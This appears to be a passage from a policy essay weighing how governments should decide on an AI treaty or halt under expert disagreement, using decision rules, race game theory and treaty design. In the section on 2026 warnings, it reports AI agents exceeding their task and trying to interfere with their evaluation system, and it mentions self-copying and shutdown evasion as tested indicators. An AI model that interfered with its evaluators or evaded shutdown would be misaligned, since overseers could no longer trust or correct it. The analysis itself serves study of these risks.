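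Lohn recommends two measures, belief and plausibility, but warns that they do not always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly when experts conflict. A government that uses a range should therefore publish its reasons for the top and bottom figures, and show how far each would have to move to change the decision. For the worst-case rule, a debate about whether the risk could exceed 5.6% would be far more useful than one about whether the panel's top figure should be 40% or 60%.

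### Changing course after new evidence

People who choose by the worst case may also abandon their own plans after learning something the plans already allowed for. Suppose that you win $100 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and that if it isn't, you are told so and can bet on red or black. Before the draw, the best plan by the worst-case rule is to bet on black, because black and yellow together have a known two-in-three chance, while red and yellow together might have only one in three. Once you hear that the ball is not yellow, red is the better bet by the same rule, because its chance is at least one in three, while black's might be zero.

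A government could do the same with a treaty, by agreeing to tighten the rules after a certain finding and then refusing when inspectors reported it. A legal obligation is one remedy, since it makes the plan harder to abandon. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) offers another by enlarging the set of probabilities so that the plan people make in advance agrees with their later choices. It also gives a condition under which this does not alter their preferences among immediate actions. If the condition fails, a government would have to rank today's policies differently just to keep its plans consistent.

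### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who think people should express all uncertainty as probabilities, object that these rules imply a probability without stating it. In the panel's case, the worst-case rule gives the same advice as expected value with a 60% risk. The Hurwicz rule with equal weights gives the same advice as expected value with a risk of about 30%, the midpoint of the range, and so does minimax regret if the choice is only between monitoring and a halt. A minister who would be unwilling to defend a 60% estimate in parliament should perhaps not adopt the worst-case rule.

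Savage came to share much of this view, although he had introduced minimax regret. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices. Savage argued that carefully studying which decision methods are never worse than others leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

The worst-case rule can also produce odd prices. If the probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 60%, a government following the rule would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, and at most $40 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't, even though the two tickets together are certain to pay $100. This is less damaging than it looks, because the same government would demand at least $60 to sell the first ticket and $99.90 to sell the second. It would miss some bargains, but nobody could guarantee it a loss by trading with it.

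Dominitz and Manski reply that there is often little credible basis for choosing one probability. A government that picks 17% because it is the panel's mean gets a precise answer, but it could not defend that choice against somebody who preferred the median of 5%. The objection is still useful as a test, because working out the probability that a rule implies shows how cautious the rule is. According to Manski, a government that refuses to choose a single figure can call its policy reasonable but cannot claim that it is the best one.

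## Waiting for evidence and commitments that depend on it

A government that cannot tell which policy is best may prefer to wait for more evidence. It can still sign a treaty if experts come to agree that AI catastrophe is likely, and it will have avoided the treaty's burdens if they come to agree that catastrophe is very unlikely. Whether waiting is wise depends on how soon the evidence arrives and what could go wrong in the meantime.

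### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. Waiting leaves time to learn how much people value the land, and developers can still build later, but they cannot restore the wilderness once they have built. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. For example, a firm that could never resell a factory should want a larger expected profit before building it than a firm that could. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two approaches are related.

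Opponents of an AI treaty see the irreversible step as creating a costly institution that may be hard to dismantle, while supporters see it as building an AI system that nobody can control. The OECD notes that a policy's costs and benefits can both be irreversible, so irreversibility does not automatically favour waiting.

A two-period example shows how these considerations compete. Suppose a government thinks that either the panel member at 1% or the one at 20% is right, with equal probability, and that evidence in five years will show which. A catastrophe again costs 1,000 units. A halt removes 80% of the risk and costs 30 units, 10 of them in the first five years. During a five-year wait, some of the risk may become impossible to remove, because a catastrophe happens or because dangerous methods spread too widely to control. The table gives the average expected loss, with the lowest figure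 in each column in bold:

| Policy | No risk becomes unavoidable during the wait | 10% does | 25% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now, with no way to lift it | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Halt now, lifted if the risk proves to be 1% | 45 | 44.6 | **44** |
| Wait, then halt if the risk proves to be 20% | **35** | **43** | 55 |

If waiting is safe, it is better than a permanent halt by 16 units. Ten come from postponing the halt's losses. The other six are the quasi-option value, the benefit of being able to avoid a halt that proves needless. If governments can lift a halt, those six units disappear, because a government that acts first can use the evidence equally well. Acting first is then better once about 12% of the risk becomes unavoidable during the wait, compared with 20% if the halt is permanent. Making a treaty easier to end therefore weakens the case for delaying it.

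People disagree about how easily AI development could restart after a pause. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be difficult to recover. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a stop would last extremely long, because people would not forget a technology that promised so much. These views are partly compatible, since investors might take a decade to return without the loss to humanity being permanent. A delay of that length would still be a serious loss to anyone waiting for a cure.

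Evidence may also fail to arrive unless governments act to obtain it. In the example, learning which expert is right is worth at least six units to a government that waits. A monitoring agreement that costs two units would therefore be worthwhile for the information alone if it raised the chance of a clear answer by about 33 percentage points.

### Whether the disagreement will narrow in time

The 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned specialists gives little reason to expect a clear answer by 2030. One of the best indicators the Forecasting Research Institute identified was whether METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

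The 5% is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect. Several indicators together might also have a larger effect than one, though related findings would partly repeat the same information. But agreement about a halt would require large changes in people's estimates. The median sceptic's estimate, 0.12%, would have to rise nearly 50-fold to reach 5.6%, the threshold above which a halt is better than monitoring. The median concerned participant's estimate, 20%, would have to fall by almost three-quarters to drop below that threshold. Agreement on monitoring would require a smaller change, since the sceptic's estimate would need to rise only five- or sixfold.

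The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Progress on one group's questions might therefore not change the other group's views. The sceptics did say they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

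Irving thinks the basic disputes will not be settled before the chance to act has passed. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine whether humanity survives. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026, he said he expected a "phase shift" as AI systems became more intelligent than people. If he is right, a method that controls today's models might fail on their successors, so good test results today would not reassure anyone who shares his view. A sceptic could equally say that the failures of today's models reveal little about better-designed ones.

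Irving's argument shows that waiting for consensus may be a mistake, but not that a halt is the right response. A government can act under uncertainty by signing the monitoring agreement instead. Irving's timetable is also a disputed forecast, and someone who expects superhuman AI to take 50 years has more time to learn.

### What the warnings of 2026 changed

The main alternative to Irving's view is that AI will cause smaller disasters before it causes a catastrophe, and that governments will respond to them. Events in 2026 partly support this. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Amodei cited the incident, along with the growing use of AI to develop AI, when he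 called for companies and governments to slow development. Wagman had previously thought it reasonable to suspect that companies asking for a slowdown were protecting their commercial interests, but now found this much harder to believe.

Some mathematicians changed their priorities too. Just after winning a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then asked Timothy Gowers, an earlier winner, to advise a new institute. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he accepted because he did not know how worried he should be. He had previously worried more about climate change. Tsimerman's decision was partly a response to danger, but he also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

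These examples show that the subject now gets more attention, but not that opinion is converging. LeCun and the leaders who signed September's call for control drew opposite lessons from such incidents. The United States agreed to an incident channel with China but still rejects international control of AI. The incidents have usefully made governments more willing to talk and share information, but have not brought a binding limit on development much closer.

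### How quickly the opportunity may pass

In November 2026 METR published evidence that there may be less time to wait than many experts had assumed. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), results on the main benchmark implied that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

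Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It is also unclear how far the result applies to work without well-defined answers. Outsiders cannot easily judge METR's reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

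In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the project. She reasons that researchers must have sped up far more than overall progress, because progress also depends on the supply of computing power. To double the overall pace, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better methods, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speed-up in methods. Since good ideas get harder to find, she estimates that labour is now perhaps ten times as productive. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

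The acceleration surprised even people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected a substantial effect, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration.

If the pace of AI progress doubles, five years bring about as much progress as ten did before. If the danger depends on how capable AI is rather than on the date, a government that had expected 10% of the risk to become unavoidable during a five-year wait should now expect roughly 20%, at which point waiting is no better than even a permanent halt. Faster progress also produces some evidence sooner, such as test results from stronger models, and AI may speed up safety research, but diplomats and parliaments are unlikely to work twice as fast.

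### Agreeing now on what to do later

While they wait, governments can also agree on what they will do if certain evidence appears. Anthropic has proposed something similar for companies. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that the company wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. Anthropic warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious rivals carried on.

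Such conditional commitments can appeal to both sides of the dispute about risk. The panel member who puts the risk at 0.1% expects the condition never to be met, and so sees little to lose by making the promise. The member who puts it at 60% expects the condition to be met soon and wants states to have a plan when it is. Despite these different expectations, they could agree to halt if inspectors find the dangerous ability and to continue if they do not.

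The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop development by default until researchers show that it is safe. This protects people who are worried about catastrophe, but everybody may lose years of useful technology. The alternative is to continue development until there is a warning, which protects sceptics against a needless halt but exposes everybody to the risk that the warning comes too late.

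Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, prefers that a company pause first and resume if others do not follow. He doubts that a conditional promise to pause is easier to obtain than a pause, because keeping the promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. Governments also tend not to act on such evidence, although a treaty makes ignoring it more embarrassing.

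### Triggers and tests

A trigger must be specific enough to protect sceptics from officials who might invoke it whenever they are alarmed, and early enough that a response could still protect people if the worried are right. Wagman argues that governments should agree on signs that would appear before a model can copy itself or evade control, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or a sharp rise in computing power. These signs would give negotiators more time but would also produce more false alarms, since a company might buy more chips only because it had more customers.

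Developers have already had trouble setting such thresholds. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A treaty that took effect only at full automation would not cover that earlier acceleration.

Tests can also become too easy. Once models pass nearly all the tasks, a test can no longer distinguish a useful assistant from a system that could transform research. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a thread that made this complaint about one developer's tests of research ability. Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor substitute. METR thought Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

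Even a fairly good test can raise too many false alarms for sceptics and miss too many dangerous models for people who worry about catastrophe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in 80% of those models but also wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. The test would find 40 dangerous models, miss ten and raise 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of its warnings would be correct. A second, independent test after each warning would reduce needless halts, but would not catch the ten dangerous models that passed the first.

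States may also disagree about whether a trigger has been met, as a dispute over Anthropic's safety policy illustrates. Cotra explains that Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

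METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in early November that it might be about to meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it already had. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

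This disagreement arose at a company that had invited the evaluators in. Two rival governments would have stronger reasons to contest a figure of 1.97, especially if they could see only redacted evidence. A treaty could reduce the problem by naming the test, the evaluators and the margin of error in advance, and by requiring a temporary slowdown while the parties argued. The slowdown would favour the side worried about catastrophe, so sceptics might insist on a short deadline for resolving the dispute.

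Companies may also abandon their conditions. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke safety promises people had relied on and made later coordination harder, though it credits the company with announcing the change openly. A binding treaty would give other states grounds for a legal complaint in such a case, but not necessarily a way to stop the training run.

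### Sunset, review and escape clauses

A sunset clause ends an obligation on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. It mainly protects sceptics, who can more easily accept a burdensome rule for five years than one that might remain in force after it is no longer needed. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the ties that bind* that the more uncertain states are about an agreement, the more they will want to limit its duration and provide for renegotiation. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties agreed to an initial term of 25 years and made the treaty permanent in 1995.

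She later tested related predictions on a random sample of treaties and found, in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), that states use limited terms more often when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk. Koremenos (2019) argues that under common conditions a limited term is also what makes a commitment credible. A government that knows it can renegotiate in five years has less reason to break a rule before then.

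Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties cannot tell how well it is working. This problem is extreme for AI treaties. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 60%, spread evenly over the years, another puts it at 0.1%, and a government thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government should still think there is a 47% chance that the first expert is right. It also could not tell from those ten years whether the treaty had prevented anything. A review should therefore rely on incident reports, inspections and experiments, and negotiators should specify these sources when they draft the treaty.

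A sunset clause endangers the side that fears catastrophe if the rules expire before the parties agree on a replacement. A review clause without an expiry date keeps the old rules in force, but any state that benefits from them can then block a change. As a compromise, less burdensome obligations such as incident reporting could continue indefinitely, while a halt would expire unless the parties renewed it.

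Escape clauses let a state suspend an obligation in an emergency without leaving the treaty. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares such flexible terms to insurance, because they let a state adjust or give up its commitments if the expected benefits prove exaggerated. Escape clauses protect governments that doubt the risk and those that fear a rival is cheating. They could fail badly under a halt on AI development, because a state might declare an emergency and finish a dangerous training run before the others responded. Requiring the state to show inspectors evidence of the emergency first would make this harder, although a state that believed itself under threat might refuse.

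### Panels that can tighten the rules

Governments could also let a scientific panel adjust technical limits as evidence accumulated, much as the parties to the ozone treaties used expert assessments. A fixed limit on computing power would fall behind the technology, so adjustable limits protect those who are worried about catastrophe. They can also protect sceptics if the panel can loosen limits as well as tighten them.

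Voting rules would determine much of the result. If four of the five panel members had to approve a tighter limit, the worried members would need the support of the expert at 1%. If four had to approve a looser one, the sceptics would need the expert at 20%. If both changes required four votes, the existing limit would usually stay in place, so the dispute would return to the limit that governments chose at the start.

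States may also refuse to let scientists change their legal obligations. The UN's scientific panel on AI advises governments but cannot bind them. Negotiators could let a stronger panel make limited changes, such as lowering a computing threshold by up to half, and leave larger ones to governments. They could also let a state opt out of a change by objecting within 90 days. This would make the arrangement easier to accept, but the states with the most advanced AI could exempt themselves.

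## When rival states gain by binding one another

A government can take the danger from AI seriously and still refuse to slow down, because the danger would remain if its rivals carried on. In the break-even formula, one state's restraint removes almost none of the risk if another state is about to run the same risk, so even a high probability of catastrophe may not justify slowing down alone. A treaty can remove much more of the risk because it restrains the rival too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

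### What one company's delay achieved

Anthropic tried slowing down alone in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also promised an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help improve its successors.

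In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this slightly understates the effect. The 14-day wait would gain more time if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

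Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock do not think his proposals would gain that much time.

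Besides time, the benefits include better security, which makes it harder for a less careful developer to steal the model. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) after earlier temporary slowdowns that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

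In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks it will probably require an international agreement. He would pause research now to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

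### A race between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. A state that races alone wins a prize worth 10 units, and if both race, each gets 5. A state that holds back while its rival races loses 5. If at least one races, there is also a chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 100 units, and a second racer does not make it more likely. The table shows what one state can expect at three probabilities of catastrophe:

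| Probability of catastrophe | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 8 | −7 | 3 |
| 7% | 0 | 3 | −12 | −2 |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −20 | −10 |

If the rival races, a state does 10 units better by racing than by holding back, however likely catastrophe is, because the danger exists either way. The probability of catastrophe affects the state's choice only when the rival might hold back.

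If the risk is below 5%, both states prefer racing to mutual restraint, so neither wants a treaty. Between 5% and 10%, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, both are worse off than if both had held back. A promise is not enough, because at 7% a state that broke the agreement undetected would gain 3 units. If its rival discovered the breach in time and resumed racing, the cheat would lose 2 units, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery exceeds 60%. Wagman argues that perfect verification is impossible and that negotiators should aim to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater to deter it.

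When the probability of catastrophe is above 10%, a state loses on average even if it races alone, so each state will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. The confidence it needs is 10% divided by the probability of catastrophe, or two-thirds at a 15% risk and one-sixth at 60%. In this range, inspections mainly reassure each side, since neither wants to cheat a rival that is keeping its word.

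The panel members who put the risk at 0.1% and 1% would advise a state to race, and the one who put it at 5% would be indifferent between a race and mutual restraint. The two most worried members would advise holding back if the state trusted its rival to do the same. A government that pooled the five estimates using the geometric mean of odds would get 4.4% and prefer to race. A government that used the arithmetic mean would get 17.2% and hold back if it was at least 58% sure that its rival would too.

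A catastrophe would also harm other countries, whose losses the two racing states ignore. If the rest of the world would lose 800 units and gain nothing from the race, the total loss would be 1,000 units, against a total gain of 10. The race would then be bad for the world if the probability of catastrophe were above 1%, though both racers would prefer to race at probabilities up to 5%. Countries outside the race may therefore have good reason to press for a treaty that neither leading power wants.

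### When the states disagree about the risk

Now suppose one state puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and the other at 2%. The sceptical state expects to gain 8 units by racing alone and 3 if both race, so it will race whatever the other does. The worried state knows this and races too, even though it believes the danger is serious, because it expects to lose 10 units if both race and 20 if it holds back.

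The worried state could pay its rival to stop. The sceptical state needs at least 3 units to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and the worried state would pay up to 10. But the sceptical state might take the money and race in secret. If discovery would end the payments and restart the race, the payment has to be at least 5 units when the chance of timely discovery is 80%. When the chance is 50%, it has to be at least 11, which is more than the worried state would pay. Side payments therefore work only if inspections have at least a 53% chance of discovering a secret race in time. The payments could be money, access to chips or a share in the benefits of AI. A state that expected such an offer would also have a reason to exaggerate its doubts about the danger.

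The sceptical state would want an enforced agreement only if persuasion raised its estimate of the risk above 5%, and reassurance alone would be enough only above 10%. Raising the estimate that far would probably be hard, since eight weeks of argument in the 2023 debate barely moved the sceptics. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, which reports an experiment on climate cooperation, suggests that negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That advice is useful when many countries can contribute, but in a race between two states, an agreement needs the sceptic's consent.

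The two governments might also both fear lesser harms. If the sceptical state expected to lose another 4 units from the race through cyberattacks or AI-assisted terrorism, it would expect a net loss of 1 unit when both raced, and would want an enforceable agreement. Wagman argues that Washington and Beijing need not trust each other or share values, because neither gains from AI systems that escape control or enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks. Shared fear of these harms is probably the most promising route to an agreement, but the sceptical state might offer only a narrow treaty on them and keep racing towards superintelligence.

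### Four strategic worlds

Two recent, more detailed models of the same problem give apparently opposite results. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state works more slowly and has no such risk, but it can still win. The value of winning safely is 1, and C is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

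C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and r is the risk from racing, set at 0.15. q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures the speed gained by racing relative to the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races.

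For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the two limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "worlds":

- **Preemption.** Both states race. With even rivals, this happens when C is below 1.6.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to, which happens between 1.6 and 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause whatever the other does, which happens above 8.9.
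- **Subversion.** A frontrunner with a large lead pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it. If the frontrunner would win an equal race 88% of the time, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, the limits for evenly matched rivals fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

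The 15% risk matters a great deal, and it is a judgement based on surveys that gave a range of answers. The next table replaces it with the panel's estimates and leaves the speed gained by racing unchanged:

| Risk from racing | Pauses if its rival does when C exceeds | Pauses even if its rival races when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 387 | 1,738 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% (the model's assumption) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
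| 20% | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.2 |

If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, as in the simpler game, the members who put the risk at 0.1% and 1% would still race. The member at 5% would pause if the rival did, and the two most worried members would pause regardless. The model therefore does not show that a moratorium is in the interest of a state that doubts the danger. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs for later work.

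Safe Harmony also depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and would build it safely if it did. Its pause alone cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If pausing meant stopping, the state could not win, so its pause would not reduce the risk, and it would always do better to race against a racing rival.

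Roussel and colleagues think growing concern is making a moratorium more plausible. They cite polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. The US government has since rejected international control of AI, so public concern has not yet affected national policy as they expected.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier result. In his model, two states are already racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the mental work that humans can. Each must decide whether to deploy it first. If V is the value of safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D each state's loss in a catastrophe, I the leader's investment and S the follower's share of the benefits, a state prefers to lead when

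(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I > SπV − (1 − π)D

A state faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it goes first or lets its rival do so. The loss therefore cancels out when the state compares the two choices, and its size gives the state no reason to wait.

Suppose AGI is 90% likely to be safe, each state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, leading takes an investment of 1 unit, and the winner takes everything. A state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 1.1 units, but it expects a net gain from deployment only if AGI is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 5 units, the leader expects to lose 6.5 units but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose 10 by following. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 23.3 but doesn't change the lower one, so the region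 grows.

This result holds across a wide range of probabilities and does not depend on how severe a catastrophe would be, but it does require that if one state waits, the other will deploy at the same level of risk. This is equivalent to assuming, in the two-state game, that the rival is certain to race. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which states choose before the race has begun and a severe enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable. Tan's model and the one by Roussel and colleagues therefore differ mainly on whether both states can still stop. A treaty with good inspections might make that possible.

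Differences in belief can make the race worse. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, deploying first is worth an extra 10 units in the example. This value rises with the cost of catastrophe, so the state that fears AI most may race hardest. A reader of StanislavKrym's post used similar reasoning to defend Anthropic, arguing that stopping alone is a bad choice if AI has about an 80% chance of going well when the company builds it quickly and 60% when somebody else does.

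Tan's main remedy is for the states to share the benefits of AGI. In the example, the follower would need about 48% of them for the leader's incentives to match the two states' joint interests. He also suggests that developers deposit money, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible for global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help and are more realistic for disasters that people survive.

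Inspections work well in this model while both states are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time to be careful. They can backfire when one state is close to AGI, because a rival that learns this may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a guaranteed share of the benefits. He doubts that a smaller disaster would stop the race unless governments used it to introduce such measures.

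### Known and unknown thresholds

Laboratory experiments show how people behave when they can avoid a shared disaster only by cooperating. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students into groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later tested narrower ranges:

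| Chips needed to avoid disaster | Loss if the group fell short | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| Exactly 150 | Unknown, €10–20 | 10 of 10 |
| Unknown, 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| Unknown, 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| Unknown, 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| Unknown, 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| Unknown, 100–200 | Unknown, €10–20 | 0 of 10 |

Students still cooperated when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold for avoiding it. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, most contributed less than they had pledged, and groups averaged only about 80 chips, below even the lowest possible threshold.

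The price of the chips explains most of this. With a range of 100–200, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth about €0.20 to the buyer, including the €0.05 payment, but €2 to the group. With a range of 145–155, the same chip lowers the chance by ten points and is worth €1.55 to the buyer alone. With a range of 140–160, it is worth only €0.80 to the buyer, who again does better by letting others pay.

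Better information can help, though not always enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play a similar game over ten rounds. Ten groups learned halfway through that the threshold was within 10% of $120. Seven of them contributed at least $120, compared with three of the ten that got no warning. The warning clearly raised contributions, but with so few groups, the difference between seven and three could have been due to chance. Only two of the seven reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety.

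AI negotiators are more like the groups that failed. They disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, which may not matter much, but they also do not know how capable AI can become before people lose control of it. A state can always hope that its next model will be safe. Barrett theorizes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that fear of crossing a threshold can enforce a treaty if avoiding it is valuable enough, but the experiments suggest that this works only when people know fairly precisely where the threshold is.

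A treaty can set its own limit, such as the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But slightly exceeding a legal limit may do no harm, so governments would need another way to deter it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions on countries that stay outside an agreement. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, which would work best against states that cannot make their own.

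These experiments involved students and small sums, and the players knew the exact range in which the threshold lay. The players also pooled their contributions, so one generous player could make up for a stingy one. But if a single AI system can cause the catastrophe, a careful state cannot make up for a reckless one, so the results are, if anything, too optimistic for AI.

### Uncertainty about who will win

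Other kinds of uncertainty may help negotiators. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, argues that a "veil of uncertainty" can make it easier for states to agree on joint institutions, because governments that cannot tell how a rule will affect them have more reason to choose one that is fair to all. These governments know which country they represent, unlike the people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who do not know their own place in society.

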